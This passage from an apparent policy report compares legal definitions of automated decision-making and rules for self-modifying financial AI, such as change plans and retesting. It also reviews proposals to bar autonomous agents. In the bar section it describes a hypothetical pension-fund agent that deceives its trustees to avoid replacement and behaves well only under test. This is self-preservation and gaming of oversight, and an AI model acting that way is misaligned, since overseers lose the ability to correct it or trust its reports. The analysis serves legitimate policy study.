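A California privacy rule covers only decisions made without human involvement, while a new employment law in the state also covers some decisions that people take part in.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed to regulate technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. That would have covered much decision support. After businesses criticised the proposal and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, the agency dropped "substantially facilitates". The final version covers technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, where a business uses it for a significant decision about a consumer.

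To "substantially replace" people means to use the technology's output without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An officer who doesn't know what a score means fails this test, as does one who needs a manager's permission to depart from it. The test is more concrete than "meaningful", but it sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement.

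Even "replace" is ambiguous. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* raises the question of whether the word covers decisions that were automatic from the start. Read literally, it would not cover an online lender that has never employed a loan officer. That reading would excuse the most automated firms, so a court would probably avoid it. The underlying privacy statute leaves a larger gap for finance because it exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, so the rules are likely to reach far fewer bank loans than their wording suggests.

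On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The ban covers only these decisions and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers who rely "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

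The corroboration duty addresses the weakness that SCHUFA exposed. Before dismissing a worker over a productivity score, a manager must look at other evidence and discard the score if that evidence does not support it. But the Act does not define "primarily", so an employer could avoid the duty by claiming that the score was one of five considerations, and the worker would have little means of proving otherwise. Enforcement falls to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), because legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is unlikely to deter a large employer by itself.

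The bill's history suggests that a narrow bar is easier to pass. In 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier version that covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. He called its restrictions "overly broad" and objected to the burden on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The 2026 version dropped most of those decisions, and he signed it. A legislature could use the same wording for decisions to stop a family's benefits or close a customer's bank account.

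### Algorithmic trading

The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since 2018, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether and when to place the order, its price and its quantity. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue.

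Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines even one parameter of an order with little or no human involvement. Suppose a pension fund asks a bank to buy €50 million of bonds by the end of the day, and the bank's trader lets an algorithm choose when to send each part of the order. The bank is engaged in algorithmic trading even though a person decided what to buy and how much. It would not be if a program merely suggested the purchase and the trader entered and managed the order herself. MiFID II applies to the part she leaves to the computer even if she is heavily involved in the rest, whereas a person's real involvement in a decision generally takes it outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

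A firm that meets the definition must test its algorithms, set limits on its orders, notify its regulator and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once (a kind of kill switch). These duties apply whether the algorithm uses machine learning or a formula from the 1990s. The rules exist to keep markets orderly, so they don't depend on harm to any particular person.

### The treasury agent and a credit score compared

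The table applies each test to the treasury agent and to the credit-scoring system of an agency like SCHUFA. The agency scores an individual applying for a personal loan, and a loan officer signs the decision but refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

| Test | Treasury agent | Credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: is it an AI system? | Probably, because it derives its own buffer | Probably, unless it is a traditional regression |
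| AI Act: is its use high-risk? | No | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not: it decides about a bank's balance | Yes, because the lender draws strongly on the score |
| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, if the officer merely follows the score |
| California privacy rules | Probably not | Yes, if the officer fails any part of the test and no exemption applies |
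| California Senate Bill 947 | No | No: it covers discipline and dismissal |
| MiFID II | No, unless it also trades securities | No |

The treasury agent is far more autonomous than the scoring system, since it acts without approval and changes its own rule, and the scoring system does neither. Yet several of the tests cover the scoring system, and almost none cover the agent. Banking supervisors would still hold the bank responsible for its liquidity and its technology, but under rules that apply to any software. A government that wanted special duties for autonomous systems in core market functions couldn't rely on these definitions to identify those systems.

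The scoring system's legal status is less certain in Britain than in the EU. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. They could hold that the lender alone makes the decision and then ask only whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

### Why the line is hard to draw

A system that acts unless a person intervenes can count as decision support in one case and as an autonomous decision-maker in another. Suppose a loan officer has an hour to review each refusal before the computer sends it. On Monday she reads every file and changes a few decisions. On Friday she has three times as many files, and most of the refusals go out unread. Only the refusals she reviewed had meaningful human involvement, even though the software was the same on both days. The lender would need a record of each review to know which applicants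 were entitled to the safeguards.

Reviewers who seldom disagree with a score are also hard to interpret. The officers who refused 196 of 200 low-scoring applicants (98%) may have followed the score blindly, or the score may have been right about nearly all of them. A regulator would learn more from checking what else the officers read and whether they noticed errors deliberately planted in the files. Evidence on how reviewers behave in practice is mixed, but the legal tests all depend on an outsider being able to distinguish a reviewer who agrees with the score from one who isn't paying attention.

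Agents create another difficulty because they break a decision into small steps. Suppose the bakery's owner is a sole trader and an agent handles her loan application. It marks the file as incomplete, asks for three years of accounts when two would have been enough, puts her in the slower queue, and closes the case when she hasn't replied after 14 days. She doesn't get the loan, even though no single step was a refusal. A loan officer who carefully reviews every application they receive may never see hers.

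SCHUFA helps here because it treats a preliminary step as a decision if the step largely determines the outcome. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 also proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which begins with "a conclusion or outcome", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*. A court could easily find that closing the file was a decision. It would find it harder to say the same of the request for extra accounts, which may have been what put her off.

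Finally, many economic decisions are not about any individual. An interest rate affects every borrower, but a central bank doesn't set it by processing one borrower's personal data, so privacy laws barely apply to it, however automatic it becomes. Similarly, if the treasury agent holds back a large payment that contains a family's money for a house, the family may lose the purchase. The automated decision significantly affects them, but it was based on the bank's balance and used no information about them. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the ICO gives dynamic pricing as an example of a decision that might significantly affect people's choices. Privacy laws could therefore cover a price calculated from a customer's own data, but they would be much harder to apply to a price that an algorithm changes for everybody at once.

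### Whether the definitions miss permissions and code

A more basic criticism is that lawmakers are defining the wrong thing. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven definitions of agentic or autonomous AI, mostly from governments and international bodies, with technical documentation from six developers. They argue that an agent's autonomy comes from ordinary engineering choices: its instructions, the tools it has permission to use, the isolation of the environment it runs in, and the orchestration code that carries out the model's output and feeds back the results. The definitions describe systems that "reason", "decide" and "learn", or that have varying degrees of autonomy. They conclude that such definitions cover software that poses no special risk and miss the choices that determine what an agent can do.

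The treasury agent example supports part of their case. Suppose the bank removes the agent's permission to release payments, so that it can only display a suggestion to the treasurer. The agent becomes far less dangerous, but it is an AI system under the AI Act both before and after the change, and its use is not high-risk in either case. The European Commission recognises that a recommendation becomes a decision if a system applies it automatically, and a few lines of orchestration code can be enough to do that. But the Act's definition of an AI system covers both, so the change does not affect whether the Act applies.

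SCHUFA is a strong counterexample to tests based on a system's permissions. Its scoring system could not refuse anyone a loan, had no access to the banks' lending systems and ran no loop of actions. It had power because loan officers at other companies habitually relied on its scores, and that habit doesn't appear in any code. A test based on effects caught the system, which an inspector checking only its permissions would have missed.

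Osmond and Jego also call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, a model either runs in a loop that acts through tools or it doesn't. The distinction is useful, but an agent in such a loop may ask for approval after every step, only before it moves money, or never. These differences of degree would matter to a bank. Their proposed definition also involves degree, since it requires "minimal human intervention".

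Their argument about learning is stronger. Most agents built on language models do not change the model as they work but store notes and read them back later, so a law triggered by "learning" might require a new assessment of software that nobody has altered. But stored notes can change what an agent does, much as the buffer changes which payments the treasury agent releases. The Commission's guidelines define adaptiveness as self-learning that allows a system's behaviour to change in use, so it is unclear whether an agent that only stores notes would count as adaptive. A bank waiting for its money would care about the change in behaviour, whatever caused it. Whether such a change requires fresh approval is a matter for separate rules.

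MiFID II's definition, which isn't among the eleven, avoids much of the criticism because it depends on which parts of an order the computer determines, not on whether the algorithm reasons or how advanced it is. An inspector can check this by looking at the code and the permissions. A similar definition for payments might cover any system that determines whether, when or how much a bank pays with limited or no human intervention. The treasury agent's control over timing would be enough to meet that definition.

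## Rules for systems that change themselves after approval

A definition modelled on MiFID II could bring the treasury agent under special rules, but its supervisor would still have to deal with changes made after testing. An agent that passed its tests in January with a buffer of £50 million may be making payments with a buffer of £30 million by June. Whether the January tests are still valid depends largely on what the agent can change about itself.

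### What a system can change

| What changes | Economic example | In use in 2026 without approval of each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical parameters | The treasury agent lowers its buffer from £50 million to £40 million | Yes, for many years in online advertising |
| Strategy within fixed bounds | An algorithm that must sell €50 million of bonds by 5 p.m. learns to sell more of them in the morning | Probably, in some trading and pricing software |
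| Stored memory or instructions | A debt-collection agent notes that people reply more often in the evening, and starts writing to them then | Yes in general-purpose agents, with less evidence from finance |
| Code | A fraud agent writes a new rule that blocks certain card payments | Mostly with a person's approval |
| The objective | A lending agent told to maximise repaid loans starts to maximise the number of loans | No clear public case in finance |

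Engineers at Google described a system of the simplest kind in 2013. It predicts how likely someone is to click on an advertisement and updates its parameters as clicks come in. Its predictions help to determine what advertisers pay. The evidence is weaker for trading strategies. Some banks have built trading algorithms with reinforcement learning, but the banks may lock the algorithms before release. The best-documented case of self-written code in finance is still the agent that helps to write a bank's card fraud rules, subject to analysts' approval. The Financial Stability Board mentions changed objectives only as a risk.

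Testing in advance is most useful for the changes at the top of the table. An assessor can try the treasury agent with every buffer from £20 million to £80 million before the bank switches it on, but she can't try every note a debt-collection agent might write to itself or every program a fraud agent might produce. If the objective changes, even a perfect record of meeting the old one is little help in predicting what the agent will do next. The table does not rank changes by harm, however, and a fraud filter that moves one number too far can block every card in the country.

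### Why self-change troubles prior approval

Approval relies on an assessor's inference that the software in use will behave like the version tested. This is reasonable for a locked system as long as its surroundings stay similar. For a self-optimising system, the inference gets weaker with every change, and there may be no obvious moment to test again. The treasury agent can retune its buffer on 250 evenings a year, so approval of the original version would cover only the first day.

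Some proposals would forbid self-improvement altogether. Existing rules mostly allow a range of changes approved in advance and require a new assessment for anything outside it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and adapting brings no duties by itself. The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Before such a system goes into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of credit-scoring systems do this without an outside assessor.

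A later change can require a new assessment. Article 3 of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one. Recital 128 in the Act's preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a modification. A bank that substantially modifies a scoring system it bought becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment.

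Article 43 makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might document that its credit model can adjust the weight it gives to missed payments by up to 20% either way, and show that the model stays accurate across that range. An adjustment of 10% would then need no new assessment.

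CERRE, a Brussels think tank, interprets the exception in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. But it points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that wants to avoid repeating the work will presumably describe as wide a range of changes as it can. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company has to check that range before the system goes into use.

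Many routine updates are hard to classify. CERRE discusses a recruitment system that an employer retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. The employer might also change the scoring weights on a settings page, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Each update could be a substantial modification or ordinary maintenance, depending on what the initial assessment anticipated. CERRE wants the European Commission to publish lists of examples of both, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to CERRE's series, and they would benefit from predictable rules, though regulators and civil society groups also discussed the drafts.

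The definition refers to a change to the *system*, so it can cover more than the model's parameters. CERRE lists new tools and revised standing instructions among the changes that may alter a system's risks. By the same logic, a note that an agent writes to itself could be a substantial modification if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it. This test is appropriate at least for a lender's agent that stores the note "applicants from this postcode rarely finish the form" and then stops following up on their applications.

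A planned change to one system can also disrupt another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system's risk scores determine how sensitive another system's alarms are. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because their makers tested them with the old scores. The same could easily happen in lending. Suppose a bank accepts applicants who score at least 600, and the credit agency recalibrates its model so that a score of 600 means a 5% chance of default instead of 3%. The bank now accepts riskier borrowers without having changed anything itself, and the agency may have stayed within its documented range.

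### Feedback loops

For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 15 of the AI Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these loops can cause distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use come to differ from its training data.

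Lending has a feedback loop because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose a lender's model is trained on ten loans to florists, three of which defaulted through bad luck although the true default rate is one in ten. The model starts rejecting florists, so the lender gets no new evidence about them, and its records still show a default rate of 30% however often the model retrains. The lender can break the loop by accepting a few randomly chosen florists whom the model would reject, but it will lose money on some of them.

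A locked model can have the same problem. If the lender's staff retrain it once a year on the loans it approved, the florists stay excluded. The duty on feedback loops refers only to systems that continue to learn in use, so it might not apply to this lender, though the Act's general requirements on data and accuracy would still apply.

Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, which Recital 155 calls key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. But none of these duties applies to the treasury agent, because its use is not high-risk, and they don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Even then, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), operators of systems already in service will have to comply only if the design changes significantly after that date. A lender could put a self-learning model into service in November 2027 and argue that what the model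 learns later does not change its design.

### Predetermined change plans for medical devices

The most developed rules for approving changes in advance come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to market a device that uses AI. The FDA authorises the planned changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can later make them without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

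Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, promise to release a new version only if it still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, and assess whether more false alarms would delay other patients' care. Changing the software to look for tumours would fall outside that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that such changes can still require a new application.

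A banking supervisor could require a similar plan for the treasury agent:

- **Modifications:** the buffer may move between £40 million and £60 million, by no more than £1 million a day.
- **Method:** before each change, the agent replays the past year's payments, including the ten worst days, and keeps the old buffer if the new one would have left the account short.
- **Impact:** the bank estimates how much longer other banks would wait for their money at each end of the range.

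This would be stricter than the AI Act's exception in an important respect, because someone other than the bank would examine the plan before the agent started work. Approval would cover both the range of permitted values and the procedure for testing each change.

Fixed test data is less adequate in finance than in medicine. Software that detects strokes does not affect how many people have them, so a fixed set of scans can fairly test each new version. But when the treasury agent delays its payments, other banks may delay theirs in response, and a replay of last year's payments will not show this. A financial change plan would therefore need a live trial with small amounts as well as a replay.

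### Retesting trading algorithms

RTS 6, a 2017 EU regulation that supplements MiFID II, already requires firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying it and again before substantially updating it. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The tests must check, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working under market stress.

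These rules suit software that people update in versions. The regulation does not define how large an update must be to count as substantial. An algorithm that adjusts itself slightly after every trade may never make a single change that anyone would call substantial, so a firm might never retest it on this ground, even if it trades quite differently after six months.

RTS 6 has other safeguards that depend less on noticing an update. Firms must set limits on an algorithm's orders before they deploy it, monitor its trading in real time, and review their trading systems every year. The limits should work even for an algorithm that learns, provided they are in separate software that it can't alter.

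### Bank models in the United States and Britain

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank generally validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it as products, clients and markets change. If performance departs meaningfully from expectations, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. How often the bank revalidates the model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

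This is sensible advice for a conventional credit model, but it has little legal force. The guidance states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker (2026), criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest problems alone. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including agents.

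The footnote does not define agentic AI, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers the treasury agent. If the agent counts as agentic AI, the guidance excludes it. If it doesn't, the bank could still argue that trying a few buffers and choosing the cheapest is simple arithmetic, which the guidance also excludes. The guidance would cover a machine-learning model that only forecasts the day's payments, even though that model can't move money.

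In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, Breeden explained that the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk apply whatever technology a bank uses. A bank therefore can't avoid them by calling its model an agent. But because the principles are broad enough to cover every technology, they may not specify how far an agent can retune itself before someone must validate it again. The Bank intends to build on them in 2026, and its Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

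### How small changes add up

A limit on the size of each change is an obvious safeguard, but by itself it is a weak one. Suppose the treasury agent may release any single payment of up to £5 million, and the bank lets it raise that limit by at most 2% a week. After *n* weeks of maximum increases, the limit is:

*L(n)* = £5 million × 1.02ⁿ

The first weekly increase of 2% raises the limit to £5.1 million, which is unlikely to worry anyone. After 52 increases the limit is about £14 million, or 2.8 times the original, whereas without compounding it would be only £10.2 million. After two years it is about £39 million. Every increase has complied with the rule, but the agent can now send payments almost eight times as large as any the bank originally tested.

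A cap on the total increase solves this. If the limit may never exceed £6 million without new approval, the agent can make nine full increases, but it needs approval for a tenth, which would take the limit to about £6.1 million. The cap must be based on the figure the bank originally approved. If the agent could instead go 20% above the limit at the start of each quarter, the limit could still reach £10.4 million within a year.

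Limits can also multiply one another. Suppose the agent may make 100 payments a day and can also raise that number by 2% a week. After a year, the most it can send in a day grows from £500 million to about £3.9 billion. The bank therefore needs a cap on the daily total as well as on each payment.

The same reasoning should apply to substantial modifications under the AI Act. A credit model might change a little every night for a year without any single change affecting its compliance. Comparing each version with the previous night's would never trigger a new assessment. The Act's definition refers to what the provider planned in the *initial* assessment, which supports comparing the model with the version the provider first assessed.

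### Whether freezing a system is safer

Critics of locked systems object that freezing them is also risky, because data and markets change. If a clearing house doubles its debits without warning, a treasury agent frozen at £50 million may have to borrow every afternoon. Criminals have unlimited time to find the weaknesses in a fraud model that never changes. Article 15 addresses this problem by requiring high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A lender that freezes its credit model and ignores it for five years may well breach that requirement.

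The usual reply is that retraining can be scheduled and approved. A bank can retrain a copy of the model every month, test it against the current version, and have someone approve the replacement. Between updates, the locked model still responds to new information. For example, a locked treasury agent reacts to every payment that arrives, but the rule it follows doesn't change.

Fraud detection is a hard test for this reply because criminals adapt quickly. But the bank whose analysts approve every new fraud rule still reported lower fraud losses, so requiring approval evidently didn't prevent improvement.

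Approval may still be too slow in an emergency. A change plan could let the agent lower its payment limit immediately but require a person's approval to raise it. This protects the bank from risky increases, but a lower limit also holds more payments until someone signs them, and other banks may need the money.

For ordinary changes, a bank can estimate the cost of waiting for approval. In the earlier example, the treasury agent would have saved £3,000 a day by lowering its buffer from £50 million to £40 million. If the treasurer approves changes once a month, the bank loses at most about £60,000 over 20 working days. A large bank could reasonably accept that cost to have someone check the new buffer first. A card company losing £60,000 an hour to a new kind of fraud would need approval the same day.

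## The case for a bar

A bar is a legal prohibition on a class of systems, or on their use for a class of decisions. It is stricter than a condition such as a payment limit, because a firm that meets a condition can keep using the system. Approving a range of changes in advance works only if someone can test a system and describe which changes are acceptable. Supporters of a bar doubt that anyone can do this for the most capable systems. Some would also reserve certain decisions for humans, however well the software performs.

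Most of the best-known proposals concern AI in general, and few mention banks or tax offices. Their supporters have different reasons, which would justify different prohibitions.

### Risk grows with the control ceded

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks arise. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They grade a system by how much of a program's course the AI model determines:

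1. **Simple processor.** The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. **Router.** The model chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
3. **Tool call.** The model chooses which tool to run and what to put into it.
4. **Multi-step agent.** The model determines which step comes next and whether to continue.
5. **Fully autonomous agent.** The model writes new code and runs it.

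At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause a breach that developers did not foresee, and may override the limits on it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They would allow semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

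The researchers reached this view by collecting statements about agents from research, surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, and considered how each changes as autonomy increases. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with each increase in autonomy. Agents may also become more helpful and efficient, but the researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

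They did not compare the accident rates of real agents at different levels of autonomy, so their study is better evidence that risk rises than of how steeply. In finance, the rise is hard to dispute. As they point out, an agent connected to someone's bank account could drain it. They noted in early 2025 that, because of this danger, technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases by themselves. Payment firms are now building such agents.

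Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The example is a good argument for having a person check before an irreversible step, but a weaker one against building autonomous agents, since a law could require the check and still allow the agents.

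This bar would not cover the hypothetical treasury agent, which resembles a router because it only chooses when to send payments that the bank already owes. The agent that helps to write a bank's card fraud rules would come much closer to being barred if the bank stopped requiring its analysts' approval. Without the words "beyond predefined constraints", the bar would cover eight of the ten AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues graded, because those eight could run code.

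### Agents that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, makes a stronger claim. Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. These agents choose actions according to how well those actions serve a goal over a long period.

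A hypothetical agent runs a pension fund and aims to make the fund as large as possible by 2060. It can't pursue that goal if the trustees replace it next year. A very capable agent could work this out and show the trustees a cautious portfolio while taking large risks elsewhere. Its goal would be reason enough to do this, even if it bore them no ill will.

Testing may not reveal the problem, because an agent that recognises a test has the same reason to behave well during it. Testers could make the test more convincing by giving the agent real money and an internet connection, but then the test itself would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

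This argument challenges the basis of prior approval. The change plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices rely on tests before each new version, and those tests would be worthless for an agent that could recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass. But a regulator would still have to determine which agents are "sufficiently capable", and couldn't use their test results to do so. The regulator might use the amount of computing that went into building them, but that is only a rough guide. It is also unclear whether agents built on language models pursue any goal consistently enough for the argument to apply. It doesn't apply to the treasury agent, which plans no further than the close of business and has no information that anyone supervises it.

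### Financial supervision and risk management

In a 2021 Bank of England staff working paper, Buckmann, Haldane and Hüser compare human and artificial intelligence as decision-makers. Andy Haldane had been the Bank's chief economist. The three accept that AI outperforms people in some situations, such as processing large datasets quickly. But they argue that AI systems should not be responsible for financial firms' risk management or supervise firms autonomously, according to Central Banking's *Haldane warns against blind trust in AIs*. They prefer partnerships that combine the strengths of people and AI.

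*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre, helps explain why supervision might need such a rule. AI suits routine regulation because data are ample, objectives are clear and similar decisions recur. It is less suited to protecting the stability of the whole financial system, because crises are infrequent and mostly unique.

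A supervisor that uses AI to check whether lenders' files contain the required documents can train it on thousands of files a year, and staff can correct its mistakes. The same supervisor may have to decide only once in a career whether to let a large bank fail, and records from the last crisis describe different banks with different debts. Even a perfect score on the files would therefore be very little evidence that the system could make that decision well. People also have little practice at such decisions, and whether they make them better than AI is a separate question.

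This reasoning supports a narrower bar than the one Buckmann and his colleagues support. It would exclude autonomous systems from decisions about the whole financial system but let them check documents.

### Power that can give reasons and be removed

The legitimacy argument applies even if software makes better decisions than people. It runs as follows:

1. Public economic decisions impose costs on people who did not agree to them. A rise in interest rates costs some people their jobs or homes.
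2. The public is entitled to hear reasons for those decisions, to dispute them, and to remove whoever decides badly.
3. Software can produce text that looks like reasons, but the text may not describe what actually determined its output. It also has no job to lose.
4. Public economic power should therefore rest with people.

A central banker who votes to raise interest rates can tell parliament that she considered inflation a greater danger than unemployment. Members of parliament can tell her she was wrong, and the government can decline to reappoint her. If a self-optimising system had raised rates, the governor might be able to say only that the increase improved the system's score in simulations.

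The legitimacy argument is much stronger against self-optimising systems than against automatic ones. Opponents of a bar can respond that a minister can answer for the software, as ministers already do for the tax formula in payroll systems. Many countries also raise state pensions every year by a formula, without an official deciding each increase. Supporters of a bar can accept both examples, because a legislature chose the formula, anyone can read it, and voters can punish the politicians responsible. But if a system rewrites its own formula every month, nobody chose the current one.

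Under this argument, an official may still take advice from an AI, such as a forecast, if she can explain why she accepted it. But signing a recommendation she doesn't understand is no more acceptable than letting the software decide.

The argument applies less well to private firms. Customers can't vote out the directors of a trading firm, whether people or software choose its trades. The argument is somewhat stronger for a payment company that almost every shop depends on, because customers can't easily leave it.

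Senator Bernie Sanders makes a related point about democracy, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). His complaint is about company executives, so it would not apply to a tax authority that built its own self-optimising system. That authority would still face the question of who could give reasons for its decisions.

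### Economies that stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction. Firms currently have to take account of people because they need workers and customers, and governments have to because they need taxpayers. If AI does more of the work, firms and governments need people less and have less reason to respond to what people want.

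Each step towards this outcome can be sensible. One bank automates its lending to cut costs, its rivals copy it to keep up, and nobody votes on whether the country's banks should lend without loan officers. Kulveit and colleagues believe the process could end in an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines one economic route, in which widespread AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic needs.

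An assessor who examined each system separately might approve all of them and still miss this danger. The limit that rises by 2% a week can be missed in the same way, but here the small changes are spread over thousands of firms. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to moderate the growth of AI's influence and strengthen people's influence through research, regulation and international coordination. This supports a bar only indirectly, since a government might achieve the same result with taxes or quotas.

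*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a fair challenge, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. In November 2026 a majority of American voters opposed AI data centres in ballot measures, largely because of electricity bills and noise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Supporters of a bar could answer that people should use this power while governments still depend on them.

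### The red line against self-improvement

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should never cross. One rules out any system that can replicate or enhance itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, unless people explicitly approve and help (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

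The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. The red line on self-improvement concerns behaviour, so it would apply equally to a chatbot and a bank's AI system. Read literally, it would cover the treasury agent, which improves its own payment rule every night without anyone's approval. It would also cover the system Google's engineers described in 2013, which updates its predictions as people click on advertisements. The bank whose analysts approve every new fraud rule would already comply.

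The signatories were worried about catastrophes and probably had no objection to a bank adjusting its buffer. But their wording comes closer than any other major proposal's to barring self-optimising systems from the economy. A legislature that adopted it would need to define "improve", perhaps by excluding changes to a number within an approved range.

IDAIS wants governments to register large training runs and to require developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. Countries that failed to regulate to this standard would lose access to global markets. These proposals are not law. A later open letter, the *Global call for AI red lines*, urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 but did not settle which lines the agreement should contain.

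### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would permanently prohibit developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the term covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold that included systems that only *match* people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some current models arguably do.

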